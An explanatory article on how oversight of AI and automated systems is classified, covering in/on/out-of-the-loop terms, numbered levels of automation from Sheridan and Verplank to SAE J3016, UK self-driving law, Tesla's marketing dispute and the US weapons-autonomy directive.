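# How AI Oversight Is Classified: Types of Human and Institutional Oversight

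## What is being classified, and the basic terms

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the watching and correcting that people and institutions do to reduce the harm AI systems cause. Lawmakers, standards bodies, companies and researchers sort it into types, with terms such as "human in the loop", "level 3 autonomy" and "independent audit". A taxonomy is a set of types with stated rules for deciding which type a case belongs to. Researchers have built taxonomies since at least 1978, first for automated machinery and later for cars, weapons and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence), but these taxonomies do not all classify the same thing.

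### Two kinds of oversight

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can intervene in its operation to reduce harm. For example, when a bank's AI system refuses a loan application, a clerk may read the file, notice that the applicant's score treats a closed debt as open, and reverse the refusal. Institutional oversight means that internal bodies, outside auditors or public authorities check the organisation that builds or uses the system. An auditor or financial regulator examining the bank may ask how often clerks reversed refusals, whether applicants could appeal, and who approved the system.

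The legal literature already distinguishes human oversight from institutional oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) uses "human oversight" only for human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, and proposed institutional oversight as the main safeguard instead. A government agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, and the public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could start. The agency could still plan for human review, but it would have to produce evidence that the review will work.

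One experiment suggests that a bank might need both because a clerk can share the fault an auditor is looking for. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and credit by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Some of them saw recommendations from one of two versions of an AI system, only one of which was designed to limit bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

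Some sources group human and institutional oversight together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) puts three layers under human oversight: real-time (a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient), systemic (a designer watches for declining accuracy over many patients) and compliance (a hospital officer uses patient reports to order retraining). The compliance officer checks the organisation's conduct, so much of that work is institutional under the two-way split. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) likewise includes both easily accessible override buttons and independent third-party audits. The distinction still holds, but it has to be based on what someone examines, which job titles don't reliably show.

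The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, reproduces the definitions of "provider" and "deployer" from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A provider builds an AI system, or has someone else build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If the bank buys its scoring system from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own system for its own use is both. The provider designs the override button, but the clerk can use it only if the deployer allows enough time.

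### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the output takes effect. For example, the system can't send a refusal letter until a clerk signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person monitors it and can intervene. The system sends letters automatically, but the clerk watches a screen and can stop one. With the human out of the loop, the system sends the letters and nobody can intervene in the individual case.

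Some writers add a fourth position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, such as a monthly refusal rate, but is out of the loop for any single applicant. It also describes the tradeoffs of each arrangement. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring on the loop keeps the speed but relies on vigilance, which fades. Review over the loop can handle any volume but catches harm to individuals late.

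*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where a person's responses help to train the model. Someone who labels training data is in the loop in the machine-learning sense but has no say over any loan decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the use of the term to the Tower of Babel, because computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists apply it to quite different kinds of human involvement.

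Another difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. A clerk who signs every refusal out of the same habit is in the loop on paper, but the process is in effect automatic, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". The EDPS advises deployers to presume that a process is automated wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The loop terms describe only who can act and when, so they put an attentive clerk and one who signs everything in the same class.

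### Oversight and control

Many writers use "oversight" and "control" as synonyms, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them and calls the two together "supervision". Control is operational and happens before or while the system runs. Oversight is a matter of policy and governance, or happens after the event, or both. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight mostly detects them, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only through some control. For example, an alarm that flags a suspicious batch of refusals can prevent harm only if somebody can stop the batch.

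On these definitions, the clerk who must sign each letter exercises control, and the auditor exercises oversight. By contrast, the EDPS and Gaube and colleagues treat real-time intervention as a central case of human oversight. Manheim and Homewood themselves recognise a class of "active oversight", in which people monitor a running system and step in, although they define real-time operational action as control. They concede that "variable autonomy", where the human's part grows or shrinks with the situation, blurs the distinction. The distinction is still useful for asking whether an arrangement can stop a given harm or only find it afterwards and, if it can only find it, who has the means to act on the finding.

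### Who needs common terms

A vendor selling a scoring system to a bank can write "human in the loop" into the contract whether the software holds each refusal until someone signs or merely displays refusals to a member of staff. The bank needs to know which it is buying, because the difference determines how many clerks it must employ. It also affects who takes the blame. Green argues that human oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift responsibility for an algorithm's harms to front-line operators.

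The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", while the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Baum and Laux argue that these laws call for structurally different kinds of human involvement, though lawyers often treat them as one demand for a human presence. If they are right, a bank could comply with one law and still violate the other.

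People who compile incident reports need definitions that many coders can apply consistently across thousands of cases. Coders for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, work from a written definition for each field. Surveys also need such definitions, but they are harder to apply consistently when respondents choose their own words. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one respondent expected the energy industry to keep humans in the loop at first and move some of them on to the loop as confidence grew. Another, using different terms, foresaw AI taking over much of the routine assurance work from human reviewers. The researchers counted both as the same trajectory. They may well be right, but another coder could interpret the answers differently.

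### What makes a taxonomy usable

A usable taxonomy states its unit, the thing being labeled, which might be a decision, a task, a product or a company. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line on which machines make a product and a person inspects it. An analyst can describe the same line as an automated process plus a separate overseer, or as a single system with a human in the loop. The problem is sharper in lending, because a bank may send small refusals automatically and require a signature on large ones. "Human in the loop" then describes only some of the decisions, so it has no clear meaning as a label for the product or the bank.

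The classes must not overlap, and together they must cover every case. The three loop terms don't clearly cover every case. Suppose a clerk reads last month's refusals and reopens the bad ones. The clerk did not have to act before the letters went out and was not watching as they did, but "out of the loop" seems wrong for someone who can still correct the decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a real case in which tutors review records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. The study classes the tutors as on the loop, but "asynchronous". Manheim and Homewood use a separate label, "human-after-the-loop". Either solution works if everyone adopts it. A taxonomy also needs a way to classify cases with missing facts, which is why coders for the AI Incident Database can answer some questions with "maybe".

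Finally, people who classify the same system independently should reach the same answer. Aiken (2021) tested this in *Classifying AI Systems*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She recruited 361 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and they made 1,831 classifications using four frameworks. Each participant read short descriptions of real systems, including a missile defence system, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero and a credit-scoring system. Aiken called a classification consistent when at least 65 per cent of participants chose the same label.

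Participants agreed far more often on a system's impact on people than on its autonomy, or how much it does without human involvement. With the best of the three simpler frameworks, they reached the agreement threshold on impact for five of the eight systems and on autonomy for two. The most detailed framework, a version of one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), offered the autonomy labels high, medium, low and none. With this framework, participants reached the threshold on autonomy for only one system, a predictor of drug interactions. For that system, 76 per cent chose "medium", while the experts had chosen "low". Participants did not reach the threshold for the credit scorer.

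Aiken concludes that descriptive labels ("action", "decision", "perception") work better than "high", "medium" and "low". The evidence for this is weak, because the framework with descriptive labels also had shorter definitions than the high-to-low one. It also did little better on autonomy than a third framework, which had short definitions and the labels "significant", "some" and "minimal". Having a written summary of the classes to consult as they worked clearly helped participants.

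The choice of threshold also matters. The OECD (2022) lists autonomy among the dimensions that people classified relatively well, because a majority classified all but two systems correctly. A bare majority is a weak standard for a label with legal consequences. But the participants were members of the public working from one-paragraph descriptions, and an auditor with access to the bank's files would presumably do better. Aiken also sent the survey to US government officials, but only 11 replied, too few for her to report results.

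### The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

Taxonomies also differ in form. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier attempts to classify AI systems for governance and found the three forms named in the title. They judged each form by whether it fits its purpose, whether non-experts can apply it easily, and whether it will stay valid as technology changes. Their review covers AI systems in general, but the same forms can be used to classify oversight.

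A Switch is a yes-or-no test. One example is the GDPR's phrase "based solely on automated processing", which the consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains as the absence of meaningful human intervention. Switches are easy to remember and apply, but they divide a continuous range at one point, so they tend to include too much or too little. In this example, the difficulty is deciding what counts as "meaningful", and the rubber-stamping clerk is the hard case.

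A Ladder ranks its classes. Mökander and colleagues use the term for rankings by risk, and their main example is the five levels of potential harm proposed by Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Systems on the lowest level need no special measures. The levels above it require, in order, transparency and monitoring, approval before use, and a live interface for "always-on" oversight by supervisory institutions. Systems on the top level are completely or partially banned. Most ladders in the field of oversight instead rank systems by how much they do without a person. Aiken's three labels form a short ladder of this kind. A system with perception autonomy flags information for a human to evaluate, one with decision autonomy produces a recommendation that a human carries out, and one with action autonomy carries out its own recommendation.

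A system can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Aiken classes both AlphaGo Zero and a missile defence system as high in autonomy, but a mistake by AlphaGo Zero only loses a board game. Both scales are ordinal, meaning that they put classes in order but the steps between them are not necessarily equal, so level 4 does not mean twice as autonomous, or twice as dangerous, as level 2.

A Matrix describes each case on several dimensions at once. Manheim and Homewood's scheme for documenting supervision, for example, records when a measure operates (before, during or after the system runs), at which layer (technical, sociotechnical or governance) and with what direct human involvement (none, in, on or after the loop). That makes 36 combinations, not counting the risk that the measure addresses, though many of them will be empty in practice. The scheme has a place for both the clerk's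 signature and the yearly audit, which would be hard to show side by side in a Switch or a Ladder. A Matrix takes time and expertise, however, and Mökander and colleagues add that detailed categories become outdated quickly as the technology changes.

They also point out that a Switch is a Ladder with two rungs, and a Ladder is a Matrix with one dimension. Regulators can combine the forms, as the European Commission did in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which first defined what counts as an AI system and then ranked those systems by risk. Expanding a simpler form into a more detailed one is harder, because a bank that has recorded only its system's rung cannot tell from it who reviews the refusals, or when.

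## Numbered levels of automation, from control rooms to cars

The numbered scales that people now apply to cars and AI agents grew out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator could work the arms and sensors of a remote vehicle with a computer's help. Human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do one-off underwater jobs alone, so engineers had to decide which parts of the job to give to the computer. According to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed levels to counter the notion, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not.

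### Ten levels and four functions

In slightly shortened form, the ten levels are:

1. The person does everything up to the point of handing the job to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
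6. The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether the person should hear about it.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

Levels 1 to 5 keep the person in the loop (the bank clerk who signs each refusal works at level 5), and level 6 puts the person on the loop. Some researchers regard the step from level 5 to level 6 as a difference in kind. From level 7 upward, the person can't stop the action. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, so the scale ranks both who decides and who gets told.

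It also barely covers physical work. At MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, a student was then building a remote arm that could unscrew a nut from a bolt and drop it in a box. The operator recorded the positions and commands in advance, pressed a button, and watched the arm turn the nut until it came free. The operator could stop the arm by pressing another button or pulling the control stick. This suggests level 1, because the operator had chosen every step, but the arm carried out all the movements.

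*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with such cases by rating four functions separately, each from low to high. A system can acquire information (an alarm draws a nurse's attention to a symptom), analyse it (software combines the symptoms into a diagnosis), choose an action (it recommends a treatment) and carry the action out (a pump delivers the drug). The remote arm rates low on choosing and high on carrying out. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

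The collision-avoidance system in airliners, TCAS, shows what a single number loses. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each one could come too close. If it detects a threat, it selects a vertical manoeuvre, and a voice in the cockpit tells the crew to climb or descend. In most airliners a pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand. Some Airbus aircraft can fly it on autopilot, although the pilot can disconnect the autopilot and take over. A reasonable rating of the two versions, using the ten levels for the choice of action, would be:

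| Function | Pilot flies the manoeuvre | Autopilot flies the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | High |
| Analysing information | High | High |
| Choosing an action | Level 4: the system selects, the pilot acts | Level 6: the system acts unless the pilot stops it |
| Carrying out the action | Low | High |

The pilot of the first version has less discretion than "Level 4" suggests. In cloud, the pilot can't see the other aircraft and has little information with which to check the system's analysis, and standard procedure is to follow the instruction at once unless doing so would be dangerous. The high ratings in the first two rows reflect some of this dependence on the system. The last row matters for training, because one pilot needs to practise flying the manoeuvre and the other needs to practise noticing when the autopilot flies it badly.

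Four ratings make it harder to say which of two systems is more automated. Suppose one hospital system diagnoses patients by itself but leaves treatment decisions to doctors, while another gives modest help with both. The first is more automated in analysis and the second in choosing an action. Ranking them overall would require weighing analysis against choosing an action, and there is no common unit for doing that.

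### What the experiments found

People began to worry about partly automated jobs long before AI systems took over much office work. *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a National Research Council chapter on research needs, observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". This is dangerous when the machine fails, because someone who has mostly been watching must suddenly do the work. That person may have lost situation awareness, meaning an understanding of the system's current state and what it will do next.

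In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues used a meta-analysis of 18 experiments to test whether more automation improves performance while it works and makes things worse when it fails. They named this hypothesis after lumberjacks, because the taller the tree, the farther it falls. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within the same function, or if it extended to a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. None of the experiments set a high level on an early function against a low level on a later one, so the researchers never had to make that unanswerable comparison.

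Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating two conditions as tied when their difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau equals +1 if performance always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

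Tau averaged +0.51 across the 16 experiments that measured routine performance, and −0.34 across the nine that measured how well people did when the automation failed and they had to resume the task by hand. With more automation, people also tended to report a lower workload (−0.24, from 12 experiments) and to have poorer situation awareness (−0.29, from 11). The last two results are shaky. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, and the average was barely statistically significant.

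*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes one of the experiments that went against the lumberjack hypothesis. Participants had better situation awareness when the machine made the decisions, perhaps because they had more attention left for everything else. Other results did fit the hypothesis. Participants benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only under normal conditions, and removing them from that part of the task hurt their recovery after a failure.

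The most striking result came from the six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, which Onnasch and her colleagues examined separately. The correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Their explanation is that choosing actions keeps a person aware of the situation, and this awareness fades when the machine chooses.

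This would matter a great deal for oversight if it held generally. The boundary separates software that summarises an applicant's file for a bank clerk from software that recommends a refusal, even though the clerk is in the loop in both cases. But the evidence is thinner than −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and one of her co-authors had worked on both. Two experiments from one group justify looking for more evidence, but they are too little to base a design rule on.

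Onnasch and her colleagues found no safe middle level of automation, because each increase seemed to bring some added risk after a failure. They advised designers who worry about manual recovery to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. Earlier work had suggested that a medium level was best. In 1995, for example, Endsley and Kiris proposed five levels, which MITRE, a US research organisation, summarises as no automation, suggestions from the system, action with the person's consent, action subject to the person's veto, and full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought a middle level might preserve situation awareness while still easing the work.

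### The dispute over levels

Some of the people who build and run complex machines had already given up on levels. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* in 2012, and a set of the board's slides includes the recommendation "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". The board regarded autonomy as a capability, or a set of capabilities, limited by the system's programming. It complained that commanders did not understand the tradeoffs of putting autonomy into a mission and that designers often overlooked how operators and machines would work together, problems that a single number for a whole vehicle does not address.

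The board proposed replacing the levels with a three-facet framework, which Bornstein (2015) presented to industry three years later in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. Designers would consider the scope of control at each echelon of command, how the division of work changes during a mission, and which tradeoffs a design makes for the system as a whole. A drone might navigate by itself on the way to an area and then hand most decisions to an operator on arrival, so a single label such as "Level 6" would not fit the whole flight.

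Airlines reached a similar view through experience. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had included a table of levels from high to low in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard. Ten years later, a working group for the FAA reported that several airlines that had written such levels into their policies for pilots had since dropped them. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off separately, and the combinations can't all be ranked from low to high. The airlines told pilots to use whichever combination suited the situation.

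Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report the working group's findings in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the most thorough attack on levels. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. But they object mainly to the evidence. Only four of Onnasch's 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. One of the four tested air traffic controllers and another tested airline pilots, both groups working within their own expertise. The other two tested military personnel on unfamiliar or futuristic tasks.

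The correlations for routine performance varied widely across these four experiments, from −0.82 in one to zero in two and +1 in another. None of the three that measured situation awareness found any effect on it. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full simulator with four levels of automated procedures. Routine performance did not change, and situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack hypothesis predicts. They concluded that levels may predict how students do on simple laboratory tasks but that designers of power stations and cockpits should not rely on them.

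This is a strong argument against treating the averages as laws, but the most important prediction, about how people perform after automation fails, remains almost untested. Only one of these five experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured this, and it found no effect. Small experiments can also miss real effects, and the meta-analysis scored each miss as zero. The expert evidence therefore can't establish that skilled operators recover well from failures of highly automated systems, which is what a safety regulator would most want to know.

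Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, whose paper opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes the issue as an attempt to close the gap between research methods and fast-changing vehicle technology. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had produced inconsistent results. He wanted finer-grained models but defended keeping the existing ones until then, because they are handy and designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust it. They suspected the concept itself is faulty, in which case more detail would not help.

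Others in the exchange were more optimistic. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that researchers could address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the tradeoff model and elaborating others. Mica Endsley stated her position in the title of her reply, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. That position has an obvious basis, since anyone who builds a partly automated system has to decide which tasks to leave to people, even if they don't assign the system a numbered level.

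Critics complained that the 1978 scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. According to Sheridan's textbook, it was never meant to, which softens the dispute somewhat. Sheridan also remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. A scale that predicts human performance poorly can still be a good record of who has agreed to do what, which is mostly what carmakers and regulators need.

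### The driving levels

SAE International, a US association of engineers, first published its standard J3016 in 2014 and has revised it several times. It prepared the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization. J3016 divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and its definitions depend on two terms.

The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, braking, accelerating, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes the choice of destination and route. The *operational design domain* is the conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather at up to 60 km/h.

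| Level | Name | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system: the system either steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
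| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human driver could drive |

The table shows that the levels don't measure a single quantity. Going from level 1 to level 2 adds a second kind of control, going from 3 to 4 changes who deals with a failure, and going from 4 to 5 only removes the limits on where the system works. A taxi that handles a dense city centre may be a greater technical achievement than a shuttle on a private campus, but both can be level 4.

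A level applies to a feature while it is in use, and the same car can have several features. Someone might drive to the motorway at level 0, turn on a level 2 feature for an hour, and park with a level 4 feature that works only in one garage. "A level 4 car" is therefore imprecise, much as "human in the loop" was for a bank that signs some refusals and automates others. Under J3016, the level also describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so no single test can establish it from the outside.

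Jamieson and Skraaning also point out that the 2016 edition excludes automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, because these features intervene only briefly and the scale covers sustained control. They ask how useful a scale can be to regulators if it omits systems that steer and brake. The omission makes sense for a scale of who does the driving, since a person whose car has automated emergency braking is still driving. But it means that a level 0 car with good automated emergency braking could prevent more deaths than a level 2 car without it.

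### Who must watch the road

The step from level 2 to level 3 changes the human's job more than any other. At level 2 the car can stay in its lane and keep its distance for an hour without help, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to act without warning from the car. If the system fails to recognise a lorry stopped across the lane, the driver is supposed to notice and brake. At level 3 the system must detect the lorry. The person can look away, but must stay awake and able to take over when the car signals them to.

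Level 2 is strange in the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues. Automation usually starts with gathering and analysing information and proceeds to action. A level 2 car acts by itself, but the driver is responsible for making sure it has seen everything. The driver has to check a machine that is right nearly all the time, the same job that worried the National Research Council in 1983.

It is unclear how well drivers supervise partial automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the research before their meta-analysis as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on, and others did not. Studies also disagreed about its effect on mental workload.

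Level 3 removes the need for constant vigilance but creates the problem of handing control back to the driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the United States apply to automated lane-keeping systems, sets out the procedure. When the car approaches the end of its operational design domain or detects a fault, it issues a "transition demand" with visual and other signals. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before starting a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane. The car thus has some of the failure-handling ability that J3016 requires only from level 4. Level 3 remains separate from level 4 because its designers rely on the driver as the normal fallback.

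A person who has been reading for half an hour and must drive within ten seconds is in roughly the same position as the participants in Onnasch's meta-analysis after the automation failed. One large difference is that the car gives a warning, while the automation in many of those experiments stopped without one. The meta-analysis suggests that handover will be difficult, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether ten seconds are enough.

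### How regulators use the levels

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own scale in 2013, with levels 0 to 4, and switched to SAE's in 2016. Since 2021, its crash reporting order has required companies to report certain crashes involving level 2 driver assistance or automated driving systems (level 3 or above), with different reporting duties for each group. China's 2021 national standard also has six levels and divides the work between driver and system much as SAE's does.

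California attaches more weight to the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Its rules define an autonomous vehicle as one that meets SAE's definition of level 3, 4 or 5, and a company needs a permit to test one on public roads, but not to test a level 2 feature. Mökander and colleagues would call this a Switch made from a Ladder, because it reduces six levels to a yes-or-no answer.

The Switch inherits the weakness that the manufacturer's design intent determines the level. In letters to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in 2020 and 2021, Tesla described its feature for driving on city streets as level 2 because a human driver had to supervise it. The feature could turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights, which many people would take as signs of an autonomous car. Tesla had a case under J3016's definitions, because capability alone doesn't raise the level if the driver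 still has to watch the road. As a result, two companies can put cars with similar abilities on the same street, and only the company that doesn't require its driver to supervise needs the permit.

### Legal roles in the United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed a long review by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, uses a legal test instead of numbered levels. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" when its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. This definition is very close to the line between levels 2 and 3 in J3016. Unlike J3016, the Act also requires that a self-driving vehicle be able to travel autonomously both safely and legally, under principles that take careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark.

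The Act then assigns responsibility to three roles:

- The *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.
- The *user-in-charge* sits in the vehicle, in a position to drive it, while the self-driving feature is on.
- The *licensed operator* oversees journeys with no user-in-charge, such as a driverless taxi ride, and deals with breakdowns and other incidents.

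Suppose a car runs a red light with its self-driving feature on. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drove, and the regulator can take action against the authorised entity. The user-in-charge still has duties that don't depend on steering, such as keeping the car insured. If the user-in-charge ignores a transition demand from the car, the immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out, and they are again legally responsible as a driver.

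The roles group cars differently from the SAE levels. A level 3 feature and a level 4 feature can both have a user-in-charge, although only the level 3 feature needs that person as a fallback. The same level 4 technology may have a user-in-charge in a private car and a licensed operator in a taxi with an empty driver's seat. The role is more useful than the level to a police officer or an insurer, because it identifies whom to pursue. An engineer would find it less useful, but the Act also requires each authorisation to specify where and in what circumstances the feature may drive, which is in effect an operational design domain. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

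### Product names

Most drivers will never read J3016, so they learn what they must do while using a feature largely from its name and advertising. In 2023 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that needed constant supervision. An administrative law judge agreed after a hearing in 2025 and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before facing a suspension. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would avoid the suspension. By then Tesla had also added "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced feature.

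China's industry ministry acted faster. In April 2025, weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, it told carmakers not to advertise such features with terms like "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". The UK's Act goes further than either by letting ministers reserve certain words for authorised self-driving vehicles and making it a criminal offence for a business to use them to market anything else to drivers.

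## Weapons: human judgment over the use of force

Governments and campaigners usually classify a weapon by a person's role in its control loop, especially by whether the person or the machine selects the target. No numbered scale is as widely used for weapons as SAE's is for cars.

### How the loop terms reached the public

Military planners used these terms before campaigners did. In its 2009 long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". This appealed to planners because a computer can observe, decide and act much faster than a crew.

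The public classification dates largely from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It divided robotic weapons into three categories:

- *In the loop*: the weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.
- *On the loop*: the weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
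- *Out of the loop*: the weapon can do both without any human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch applied the term "fully autonomous" to weapons in the third category and also to weapons with a person on the loop whose supervision was so limited that the weapons were effectively unsupervised. A ban based on this definition would need a test of how much supervision is enough, which the three categories don't provide.

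People had often run together objections to autonomous weapons and objections to drones, as Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, noted when the report came out. The loop terms separated the two, because a drone pilot who picks a target and fires is in the loop. Opponents of a ban adopted the vocabulary as well. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argued that the law of war does not forbid such weapons as a class. (EU guidance later used similar terms for civilian AI.)

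Diplomats soon took up the subject. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, and that in November 117 states agreed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to hold a meeting of experts the following May. The treaty's protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

### The classes in Directive 3000.09

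The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. Human Rights Watch (2013) called the directive the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, and read it as requiring, for the time being, a human in the loop in decisions to use lethal force.

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive was more permissive than that, and it didn't use the loop terms. It allowed supervised weapons to select and attack targets other than people, without approval for each shot, to defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or very large attacks. It did not prohibit other lethal autonomous weapons, but it required senior officials to approve them.

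The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the same classes:

| Class | Who selects the target | What the operator can do next | Closest loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who chooses a target or a specific group of targets | Depends on the weapon; after a missile launch, often nothing | In |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system | Intervene and stop the attack | On |
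| Autonomous, without supervision | The system | Possibly nothing | Out |

The second class, operator-supervised systems, is a subset of autonomous weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and DefenseScoop (2023) quotes the next sentence, which includes operator-supervised systems. Human Rights Watch (2013) had pointed out the same overlap in the directive's first edition. An "autonomous weapon" in a US document may therefore have an operator watching it who is ready to stop it, while in a campaign leaflet the term probably means a weapon without one.

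The most important boundary depends on the word "select", which in the directive means deciding to attack a target. Software can find, track and rank targets and time the shot, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator decides which targets to attack. A "fire and forget" missile that homes in by itself on a ship the operator chose is also semi-autonomous. The physicist Mark Gubrud objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015 that this allows weapons that identify and attack targets on their own to be classified as semi-autonomous. His objection is strongest where the operator has chosen only a group, because the missile then determines which member to hit.

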